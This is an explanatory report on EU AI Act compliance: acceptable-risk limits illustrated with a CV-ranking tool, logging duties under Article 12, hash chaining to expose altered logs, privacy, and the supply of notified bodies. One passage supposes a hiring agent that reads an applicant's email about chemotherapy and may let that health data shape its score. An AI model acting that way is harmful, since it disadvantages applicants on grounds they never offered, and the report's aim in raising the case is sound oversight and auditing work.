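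The standard is still at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The drafting committee finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) co-produces. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as its closing date, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German standards body accepted public comments until 11 November. The catalogue entry lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission then took three months to cite the standard, as it did with the one on quality management, providers would have about five months to apply it before December 2027.

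If the enquiry is favourable and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will address the comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Objections to the treatment of acceptable risk could therefore wait for years. But a favourable result is not guaranteed. ETUC reported that the quality-management draft failed to win enough support at this stage and drew 1,288 comments.

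### The CV tool in numbers

Suppose the CV tool's provider suspects that the tool disadvantages older applicants. It counts a rejection as wrongful if the tool leaves a qualified applicant off the shortlist, and it asks a panel of recruiters who haven't seen the tool's ranking to decide who is qualified. For each age group, it calculates:

wrongful-rejection rate = qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants

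Before testing, the firm sets two limits. The rates for applicants under 50 and for those aged 50 or over may differ by at most 2 percentage points, and neither rate may exceed 10%.

Of the 50,000 applications a year, 40,000 come from the younger group and 10,000 from the older one. If one in five applicants in each group is qualified, there are 8,000 qualified younger applicants and 2,000 qualified older ones. In the test, the tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified younger applicants and 16% of the qualified older ones. At those rates, it would wrongly reject 800 younger applicants and 320 older ones a year. If the younger group's rate applied to both groups, it would wrongly reject only 200 older applicants, so the gap would keep another 120 qualified older applicants off a shortlist each year.

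The firm finds that early graduation dates lower the score, so it changes the tool to delete all dates before the model reads a CV. In a new test, the older group's rate falls to 12%. The younger group's rate rises to 10.5%, because the dates also gave some useful information about experience. The gap is now within the limit, but both rates are above 10%.

The firm therefore adds a control. The tool flags applicants who fall just below the cut-off, and a recruiter must read their CVs before rejecting them. Suppose this prevents a third of the wrongful rejections in each group.

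| | Original tool | Dates removed | Dates removed and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, wrongly rejected | 800 (10%) | 840 (10.5%) | 560 (7%) |
| 50 or over, wrongly rejected | 320 (16%) | 240 (12%) | 160 (8%) |
| Gap between the rates | 6 points | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Older applicants rejected because of the gap | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| All wrongful rejections | 1,120 | 1,080 | 720 |

The tool now meets both limits. The firm tells employers the rates and warns them not to skip the review. The firm must still judge whether 720 wrongful rejections a year are acceptable, including the 20 that result from the gap.

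Whether the tool passes depends on which measure the firm chooses. The human review narrowed the gap between the two rates from 1.5 percentage points to 1, but their ratio stayed the same. A qualified older applicant is still about 14% more likely to be wrongly rejected than a younger one, so the tool would have failed if the firm had set a 10% limit on that relative difference.

A limit on the gap alone would be a bad choice, because the firm could meet it by treating younger applicants worse. If the original tool had wrongly rejected 14% of the qualified younger applicants, the gap would have been 2 points and the tool would have passed. But 320 more people a year would have missed a shortlist, and no older applicant would have benefited. The firm also needs a large enough test set. Its 2,000 old applications would include only about 80 qualified older applicants, so one more wrongful rejection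 among them would raise the rate by more than a point.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires that each remaining risk, as well as the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgement or what test to use. Under internal control, the provider decides in the first instance.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, objected that this left no room for considering cost. They argued that, since every provider has to stop somewhere, the rule would encourage providers to stop at an arbitrary point and not explain why. They preferred Parliament's version, which introduced reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison. The final text requires reduction "as far as technically feasible"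 but has no explicit reasonableness test for the remaining risk, and lawyers disagree about whether providers may consider costs or a system's usefulness.

The choice of test can decide what a provider has to do. Suppose employers still reject 40,000 applications a year without reading them, and the provider could redesign the tool so that a recruiter has to read every one. At six minutes per application and €45 an hour, this would cost €180,000 a year. If it prevented the wrongful rejection of 180 qualified applicants a year, the cost would be €1,000 per applicant. Suppose also that a wrongful rejection costs the applicant €500 on average, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of a job worth €5,000 more than the alternative.

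- Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the firm could refuse, because the measure costs twice as much as the harm it prevents.
- Under the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", it could refuse only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly" means more than three times, the firm must make the change.
- Under "as far as possible", read strictly, it must make the change whatever the cost.

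Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the British test well suited to AI because it allows for cost but favours caution. They also point to European medical-device law, which includes the benefit to patients in the comparison. A manufacturer need not adopt a measure that would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. But a device can still fail if its benefits don't justify the risk that remains after the manufacturer has done everything possible to reduce it. A similar rule would help the CV firm here, because making recruiters read every application would leave them little use for a ranking tool.

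All of these tests require someone to put a value on the harm. Safety engineers are used to doing this for injuries, but rights are harder to value. The draft standard distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. The right not to be tortured is absolute. Annex III includes tools that help officials examine asylum applications, and a wrongful rejection might lead the state to send someone back to be tortured. No rate of such errors is legally acceptable, but neither officials nor software can eliminate them. A provider could still sensibly decide not to release its tool unless officials make fewer of these errors with it than without it, but the remaining errors would still be unlawful.

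Protection against age discrimination is more flexible. EU law allows an employer to use a neutral practice that disadvantages older people if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would ask why the employer needed this tool and whether a fairer one was available. Showing that the gap was within a limit the provider had chosen wouldn't answer those questions.

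Totals can also hide who is harmed. Removing the dates helped 80 older applicants, but 40 younger ones lost a place on a shortlist. That is a net gain of 40 if only the number of errors matters. The table also treats each application as if it came from a different person. If the same people apply to many employers that use the tool, the 160 wrongful rejections in the older group could be 16 people losing ten chances each. That is much worse than 160 people losing one chance each, but the rate is the same.

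Numerical limits are still worth having. Courts weigh qualified rights against other interests, and a provider that sets a limit in advance must at least stop and fix a tool that exceeds it. But the provider also has to explain why it chose that limit, and an assessor may learn more from the explanation than from the number.

### Who should set the limit?

At present the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The provider knows its system best, and an error rate that is tolerable for ranking applicants would be too high for guiding a scalpel. But the provider also pays for further safety measures, so it has a financial reason to decide early that the risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They allow that the earlier level may have been too cautious, but object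 that Google changed it to keep up with OpenAI, not to serve the public interest.

Standards bodies could set limits instead. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that these bodies have the expertise or political legitimacy to do so, since most of their members come from industry and have little experience with human rights. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in EU lawmaking, similarly insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights. Leaving acceptable risk levels out of prEN 18228 fits this position, but it returns the decision to the provider.

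Public authorities have a better claim to decide what risk is acceptable. Fry, drawing on work by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, says that deciding what level of risk is tolerable is one of the regulator's essential tasks in any risk-based system. The Commission wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to make these judgements or at least guide them, with input from the people affected. Parliament's draft of Article 9 would have involved experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but the final article does not require providers to consult anyone.

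The usual objection is that no single limit suits every system, and officials can also choose a poor one. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate suggests discrimination. The rule compares all applicants, but it can also be applied to only the qualified ones in the example. The original CV tool shortlisted 84% of qualified older applicants and 90% of qualified younger ones. Since 84 is about 93% of 90, the tool would have passed, even though it wrongly rejected older applicants 60% more often.

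This is a reason to choose the measure carefully, but not to leave every choice to providers. CV-ranking tools are similar enough that the Commission could prescribe how providers measure wrongful rejection and set a maximum gap, which individual providers could tighten. Authorities could then compare tools, and a provider could not pick whichever measure made its own tool look best. For unusual systems, the provider would probably still have to set the limit itself, but the Commission could require it to consult the people affected and record their objections.

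## What must a high-risk system log, and what can the logs prove?

Tests before release can't show whether a system stays within its provider's limits once people start using it. To check this, an authority needs a record of what the system did, and Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record this automatically in logs. A log can show which version of the CV tool scored an applicant, and when, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the score was fair.

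### What Article 12 requires

A high-risk system must be technically able to record events over its whole lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes that decide which events matter:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose)
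- helping the provider with post-market monitoring
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. Beyond that, the provider of the CV tool has to decide what to record. One provider might log every score and another only the final shortlists, and both could argue that they comply.

Only remote biometric identification systems have a fixed minimum for what they must be able to log. The face-identification system must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border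 and asylum authorities where the rule would be disproportionate.

Suppose the system wrongly matches a man to footage of a burglary. The minimum log would contain the image, the name of the database and the names of the people who checked the match. It need not contain the software version, how close the match was, or what the checkers concluded. It also leaves out searches that found no match, so an authority couldn't use it to calculate how often the system misses people who are in the database. Logging those searches would mean storing the faces of everyone who walked past the camera, which is a good reason to leave them out.

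A non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests logging some of the missing fields, including the confidence level, the camera and any software updates. Its example is a face-recognition system for workplace attendance. That system may not count as remote identification if employees step up to the camera, but the fields would also suit the burglary case.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

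Article 12 is a design requirement and does not oblige anyone to keep the logs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions that must keep records under financial services law keep the logs as part of those records.

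Who controls the logs depends on where the software runs. If the CV tool runs on its provider's servers, the provider keeps the scores, but the recruiters' decisions may be in the employer's recruitment software. In that case, neither company has the whole history of an application. The laboratory that runs the underlying model may have a record of each request, but neither article requires it to keep any logs, because it is not the provider or deployer of the CV tool. The small firm would have to negotiate any record-keeping in its written agreement with the laboratory.

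The ten-year retention period applies to the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity, not to the logs. Three years after a rejection, an authority could still read how the tool was supposed to log its decisions, but the log itself might no longer exist.

Whether six months is enough depends partly on national law. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, so a six-month log would usually still exist. In France, the applicant has five years from discovering the discrimination. If a French employer deleted its logs after six months, both the employer and the applicant could lack evidence in a case that began four years later.

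The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require providers to plan for longer log retention when a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm. The logs would have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would work well for an injury that appears months after treatment, but less well for hiring, where many rejected applicants never discover the harm and the retention period would have no obvious end date.

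### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to help providers decide what to log. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how AI systems in general record events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, relates this to Article 12 of the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN to avoid developing the same material twice. The European standard contains the annex that maps its clauses to the Act, and a provider would follow that standard to obtain the presumption of conformity.

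CEN defines an event in prEN 18229-1 as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. This is useful for checking the human review of applicants just below the CV tool's cut-off. If a recruiter rejects one of them without opening the CV, the failure to open it is an event, and a system that records only actions would miss it.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Monitoring can trigger an entry when it detects bias, an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour, and so can a person's intervention during human oversight. A typical entry has a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the logged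 data and a severity level.

The provider decides which of these events to log based on risk. In the technical documentation, it must justify its criteria, its timestamp precision, and any limits due to storage or privacy. It must also specify how failures are handled, such as a full log memory. These explanations could be more useful to an assessor than a sample of the log, because they show what the provider decided to leave out.

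According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, so the European draft has a clause on reassessing which events to log. Reassessment only improves later logs, because nobody can recover events the system didn't record earlier.

Much of the required content concerns software faults. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the drafts at that time by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, entries must cover details such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. A CV tool that marks down applicants with long careers produces no error code, because every request succeeds and every score looks normal. Only a check for bias would trigger an entry.

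For traceability, the European draft also says that logs should let an authority or provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The CV tool's logs could fully meet this aim and still not show that the tool treated older applicants worse.

For face identification, the draft defines a period of operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A system that compares passers-by with a watchlist all night might therefore need to log only one start time and one end time for that period. The times of individual matches would have to come from other log entries.

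Like the European standard, ISO/IEC 24970 still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in a standards repository, still listed it at that stage in December. In November, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* listed the German edition as a project. Such lists can lag, so ISO might publish the standard before they show it.

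CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European logging standard and 14 June for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. The logging standard would therefore come out two weeks before the standard it relies on. If citation again took three months, providers would have about three months to apply the logging standard before December 2027. They would also need the risk-management standard, to which it refers. The draft logging standard that CEN circulated in May 2026 covers only logging, although its earlier title also included transparency and human oversight, so providers would need other sources for those two subjects.

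### A log entry for the CV tool

AESIA advises providers to start with the measures in their risk-management system and ask, for each one, whether they will need evidence of a particular event. For the CV tool's human review, the log should show which applicants the tool flagged and what the recruiter did next. For one application, it might contain this:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-14T09:26:53Z |
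| Event | Application scored |
| Version | Tool 3.2, settings 17, plus the exact version of the laboratory's model |
| Input reference | Application 31877, vacancy 204, digital fingerprint of the CV file |
| Score | 61; cut-off 64; flagged for review |
| Explanation | Good match on accounting software, little evidence of leading a team |
| Human action | Recruiter 07 opened the CV for 8 seconds, then rejected the applicant |

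The recruiter acts hours after the tool calculates the score, so in practice the tool would write separate entries for the score, the opening of the CV and the decision. The application number links them.

If each entry takes up a kilobyte, 50,000 applications a year produce about 150 megabytes of logs. Adding a copy of every CV, at 200 kilobytes each, would bring the total to roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The cost of storage therefore hardly justifies leaving detail out of the CV tool's log. Video takes up much more space. A thousand hours of footage at 2 gigabytes an hour would need 2,000 gigabytes, whereas 20,000 matched faces at 100 kilobytes each would need only 2 gigabytes.

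Suppose the applicant complains five months later. The record would answer some of the obvious questions:

| Question | Can the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which version of the tool scored the applicant? | Yes |
| Did a recruiter open the CV before rejecting the applicant? | Yes |
| Did the recruiter consider the CV properly? | No, but eight seconds is a reason to ask |
| Why was the score 61? | Only if the explanation is accurate |
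| Would the score have been higher without a career break? | No; someone must run the same version on an altered CV |
| Was the applicant qualified? | No |
| Does the tool disadvantage older applicants? | No; this takes many applicants, their ages and an independent judgement of who was qualified |

The explanation is the field most likely to mislead. If the language model writes it, the text may sound plausible without naming the factors that changed the score. A judge might give it too much weight because it is the only part of the record that reads like a reason.

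Rerunning the tool gives better evidence, but the firm can do this only if it still has the CV, the settings and access to the same model. If the laboratory has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the laboratory can run the version recorded in the log.

Many log entries together can prove more than a single entry can. A recruiter who spent eight seconds on one CV might have already read a printed copy. But if the log shows that the same recruiter rejected 400 flagged applicants in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, the employer could hardly claim that the review worked as the provider intended.

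### Showing that nobody altered the log

An employer facing a discrimination claim might be tempted to change those 8 seconds to 80. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a way to detect such changes. One common method is hash chaining, which links each entry to the previous one.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces fingerprints of 256 bits. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the system calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

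new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry)

A toy version computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation uses 1 instead.

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Altered number | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
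| Score | 61 | 68 | 61 | 68 |
| Seconds the CV was open | 8 | 84 | 80 | 56 |
| Decision (2 = rejected) | 2 | 90 | 2 | 94 |

The second entry's fingerprint is 84, the last two digits of 7 × 68 + 8 = 484. If someone changes the 8 to 80 but leaves the fingerprints alone, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 56, which doesn't match the recorded 84. The recalculated third fingerprint also changes, even though the third decision is the same.

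A careful forger would also replace the fingerprints, changing 84 and 90 to 56 and 94, so the chain would look consistent. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the employer sends the tool's provider this fingerprint every evening, the provider has 90 on file and can expose the forged 94. The provider doesn't need to see any applicant's data to do this.

Hash chaining can't detect events that the system never recorded or entries that were false from the start. If a recruiter leaves a CV open for ten minutes without reading it, the log will show a ten-minute review.

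### Logs and privacy

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose and keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. But a log is most useful when it contains as much as possible, because nobody knows in advance what a later investigation will need.

AESIA's sample record for a tool that recommends employees for promotion shows how much a log can contain. It includes each candidate's education and work experience, the scores, the assessors' comments, and the final decision with its justification. A similar log for the CV tool would create a second copy of thousands of career histories, mostly those of people who didn't get the job. Anyone who stole it would also learn how the employer had judged each applicant.

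The logging duty gives providers a reason to process some personal data, but Article 12 doesn't list the fields a CV tool must log. A provider therefore can't cite the article alone to justify every detail it records, and has to explain how each field serves one of the three purposes.

Several measures reduce the conflict, though each has a cost:

- **Log a reference to the CV, not a copy.** The fingerprint in the sample entry can later confirm that a CV is the same file the tool scored. But once the employer deletes the CV, nobody can rerun the tool on it.
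- **Use an application number in place of a name.** The employer keeps the list that links numbers to people, and the provider sees only the numbers. Detailed career histories may still identify someone.
- **Store ages separately.** A small team can use them to check for bias without showing them to recruiters.
- **Reduce old entries to totals.** Monthly rejection rates for each age group can reveal a growing gap for years afterwards, but they won't help an individual applicant prove a claim.

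Deletion also conflicts with hash chaining, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate file and put only their fingerprint in the chain, so that the firm can delete the data and auditors can still check the chain. If the deleted data are easy to guess, such as an age, someone could recover them by calculating the fingerprint of every possible value until one matched. The firm can prevent this by combining the age with a secret random number before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that number along with the age.

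The log records recruiters as well as applicants. An employer might well use the entry that shows how long a recruiter had a CV open to measure the recruiter's productivity, unless someone restricts access. VDE reports that the ISO draft lets each system's governance rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only if they can guarantee secure storage and delete the logs when they no longer need them.

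### When a complete log still proves too little

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still fail to establish the legally relevant facts. A log can answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can derive the correct answer from its contents, which is impossible if two sequences of events with different answers would leave identical logs.

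Logs may not show whether human oversight was possible. For example, two companies might use the same CV tool, which has a button that lets recruiters put an applicant back on the shortlist. If recruiters at one company may use the button for any applicant, but those at the other have been forbidden to use it by their manager, both companies' logs would still show a score followed by a rejection.

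According to Janssen, a record that can answer such questions must connect events to the relevant legal categories, for example by marking a file as health data or a recipient as outside the company. It must also contain the relationship the answer depends on, such as which document a message drew on or whether someone's permission was still valid at the time. An ordinary log that records only the action, the time and whether the system allowed it does neither.

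One of Janssen's cases involves two AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of steps on their own. The first is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned takeover, and the second is allowed to send messages to the company's traders. Both stay within their permissions, and the log shows an authorised reading and an authorised message. The legal question is whether information from the documents reached the traders, which can't be determined from the log unless it also records what information the message was based on.

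The argument is sound, but partly because Janssen assumes an ordinary log that leaves out the necessary information, which therefore can't be recovered from it. Investigators also rarely rely on a log alone. They could ask the manager about the forbidden button or read the message to the traders. The stronger practical point is that such evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks for it, whereas a label such as "health data" can remain in the log after the firm has deleted the data.

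Janssen proposes an experiment that could show how much adding information to a log helps experts judge a case. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would have a plain action log, the second a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a log with both this tracing and legal labels. If the first panel did about as well as the third, Janssen's criterion would be wrong or trivial for these cases. The July 2026 report contains the plan but no results.

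It is also debatable whether a log that can't support such findings satisfies Article 12. The article requires systems to record events relevant to identifying risks, so an authority could reject a log too thin for that purpose. Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires legal labels, and relies more on Article 14, which covers human oversight. On this view, a provider may have met its logging duty even though the deployer can't show that anyone could have intervened.

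The criterion leaves out fairness, robustness and explainability because these concern patterns across many cases. It therefore excludes the most important question about the CV tool, whether it disadvantages older applicants.

### An agent that takes many steps

Suppose the provider replaces the CV tool with an agent that takes 40 steps per applicant. It reads the CV, searches the employer's correspondence, looks up qualifications online, writes a summary at step 25 and gives a score at step 40. At step 12, it opens an email in which the applicant asks to move an interview because of chemotherapy. The applicant later asks whether the illness influenced the result.

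At one kilobyte per step, the log of 50,000 applications would total about 2 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store but much harder to interpret. A plain log would show that the agent opened an email, wrote a summary and assigned a score, all with permission. With Janssen's additions, a label would also show that the email contained health data, and a link would show that the agent had the email available when it wrote the summary. If the log also contains the summary, and the summary mentions the chemotherapy, the applicant can prove that the information reached the scoring step.

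If the summary doesn't mention the illness, the result is less clear. A language model on a long task often keeps earlier material in its working text, so everything it writes after step 12 could depend on the email. A log that recorded every possible dependence would mark all 28 remaining steps without showing which ones the email affected. Janssen acknowledges that the method doesn't capture what happens inside a model, or where a summary's information came from if the summary obscures it.

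To find out whether the email changed the score, an investigator has to compare runs of the agent, for example 50 with the email and 50 without it. If the average score were 61 with the email and 66 without it, and the scores varied little within each group, that would be strong evidence of an effect. Computer scientists call the absence of any such effect noninterference. An investigator generally can't establish it from the record of a single run, however detailed, because the record doesn't show what the system would have done with different information.

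This comparison works only if the log contains the content the agent received at every step, including web pages that may have changed since. The investigator also has to replay the stored replies instead of letting the agent contact real people again. Storing this content makes the privacy problem worse, because the log would also contain the email about chemotherapy.

The provider could avoid much of the difficulty by splitting the agent into one part that gathers information and another that calculates the score from the CV and a short list of approved facts. The log would then only need to record everything the scoring part received. If that record is complete and the email isn't in it, the provider can show that the score didn't draw on the email. The CV might still contain a gap from the months of treatment, but an investigator could see the gap in the log and test its effect directly.

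## Who may act as a notified body, and are there enough of them?

Only a notified body can issue the certificate that the maker of the face-identification system needs. To become one, an organisation must satisfy a member state that it is competent and independent. The member state then notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the name. These rules have applied since August 2025, but designation has been slow, and there may not be enough notified bodies when the high-risk rules start.

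### From application to designation

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants and monitors them after designation. The authority may not sell assessments or consultancy itself, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 28*, a page on the Commission's help site for the law. Its staff need expertise in fields such as AI and law, including fundamental rights. An organisation that wants to become a notified body goes through these steps:

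1. It applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established and lists the types of AI system it can assess. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 29* also asks for an accreditation certificate, if the applicant has one. This is a national accreditation body's confirmation that the applicant meets the requirements of Article 31. Applicants without a certificate must prove this with other documents.
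2. The authority assesses the applicant, or the member state has its accreditation body do so. The officials who take the decision must not be the people who carried out the assessment.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notification states which activities and types of AI system it covers, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, a law firm's copy of the original text, sets out.
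4. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it isn't. If nobody objects, the organisation can start work.

Accreditation therefore shortens the procedure but doesn't replace it. An accredited company whose government hasn't notified it cannot issue a valid certificate.

The Commission can also step in later. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, it must investigate, where necessary, when there is reason to doubt a body's competence. If a body falls short and its government does nothing, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself.

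### What an assessor must be able to show

A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* also bars the organisation, its managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and from consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. For example, a company that helps the face-identification maker repair its training data can't then certify the result.

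The article is less exact about competence. It requires the body to always have enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements, but doesn't specify how many people are enough or what qualifications they need. The body can hire outside experts, but its own staff must be able to judge their work.

These two demands are hard to meet together. People who understand modern AI systems well have mostly learned by building them, and an assessor can't employ someone who still builds them on the side. It can recruit from AI companies, but they usually pay better. Article 31 sets no waiting period for such recruits, so an engineer who left the face-identification maker last month could apparently join the team that assesses its system, unless the notified body's impartiality procedures prevent it.

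Assessors must also keep what they learn confidential, except from their notifying authority or where the law requires disclosure. The duty extends to subcontractors. Without it, few makers would willingly share their training data with a company that also works for their rivals.

### Competence by product and by technology

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added Annex XIV, a list of codes that applicants must use to say what they can assess. Codes starting with AIP refer to products, and those starting with AIB refer to biometric uses. Codes starting with AIH describe the technology and can be combined with either.

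| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI under the eleven product laws in Section A of Annex I, with one code for each law |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data, such as tables |
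| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment, other than those under AIH 0401 |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The face-identification system would need an assessor designated for codes AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. If its maker rebuilt it on a general-purpose model, the technology code would change from AIH 0204 to AIH 0301, and the original assessor's designation might not cover the new version.

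The fourteen product and biometric codes and eight technology codes can be paired in 112 ways. Some pairings are improbable, but with so many, a simple count of notified bodies can mislead. For example, twenty bodies that all specialise in medical images would be no use to a company selling voice-based emotion recognition.

The annex has no code for hiring tools because no notified body assesses them. If the Commission extended third-party assessment to the CV tool, it would first need to add a code for it. It can add codes by delegated act, but only "in light of technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence", and a decision to distrust self-assessment does not meet that condition.

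The technology codes do not clearly show whether an assessor can examine a model's architecture, because the machine-learning codes mostly sort systems by the data they process. A face-identification system belongs under AIH 0204 whether it uses a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small local patterns, or a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another. A transformer that processes text belongs under AIH 0203 or AIH 0301. The law's recitals suggest a closer link to architecture, since they describe the codes as covering the "underlying types and technologies" and state that the codes should ensure that bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess.

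Sorting by data is still useful, because someone who has tested many image systems knows to ask about poor lighting, camera angles and partly hidden faces, and will notice if the test photographs are too easy. But a body could have plenty of this testing skill without employing anyone who can work out from a network's weights how it tells two faces apart. Neither Annex XIV nor Article 31 explicitly requires skill in interpreting weights. It would be difficult to require, because there is no settled method on which to examine applicants.

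It is unclear which agents fall under AIH 0401, the code for emerging technologies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in April that the Act had no legal definition of an agent. Three months later legislators added "Agentic AI" to the annex, still without defining it. AIH 0401 is for technologies that no other code covers, but most agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 covers, so a careful assessor would apply for both. Nannini and colleagues also argue that an agent's architecture reveals little about which rules apply to it, because most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls on other software. They say the rules depend more on where the agent works, what it can do there and whose rights it affects. If so, an assessor of agents needs to know about permissions, connected software and long chains of actions, and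 the code doesn't show whether the assessor has that knowledge.

### A shorter way in for product assessors

Most of the organisations likely to assess AI already assess something else, such as medical devices or lifts. The 2026 amendment is meant to spare them a second full procedure. A body applying for designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment. Bodies that already have a product designation can use the same procedure, and a body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

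The joint procedure is available only if the product law provides for it. Otherwise, the applicant can reuse its existing certificates as evidence but must still apply separately. Bodies that want to assess only biometric systems can't use the joint procedure because there is no corresponding product law.

The amendment also lets existing product assessors check high-risk AI in the products they assess against the AI Act before they are designated under it. Their notification under product law must have included an assessment of whether they meet four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, the consultancy ban, professional competence, and internal expertise. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

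The transitional arrangement has no clear end date. The article gives only the deadline for applying, which suggests that a body that applied on time may continue assessing while it waits for a decision. According to a recital, however, the power to assess lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for regulated products take effect. The article is the binding text, so the longer reading is probably right, but a manufacturer planning an assessment in spring 2028 would want its assessor to confirm this in writing.

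The expertise condition could also exclude many bodies. Article 31 refers to experience with the relevant types of AI, and an authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago is unlikely to have checked for that. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, has warned that its members might need a completely new designation.

### How many are there?

The official count comes from the list of notified bodies that the Commission must publish and keep up to date under Article 35, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Other claims need to be read carefully because companies and journalists often confuse accreditation with designation.

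The large German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described it as the first "officially authorized" organisation, but DEKRA had claimed only accreditation. Accreditation is evidence for an application to become a notified body and does not allow DEKRA to issue certificates under the Act.

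Compliance vendors have also said that Germany has three notified bodies, but official German sources give this little support. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that the authorities already responsible for each product sector would also take on AI, but it names no designated body. Germany's law for implementing the AI Act took effect only on 29 July 2026, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). A designation could have happened earlier because the EU rules already applied, but the three may just be companies that had accreditation or had applied for it.

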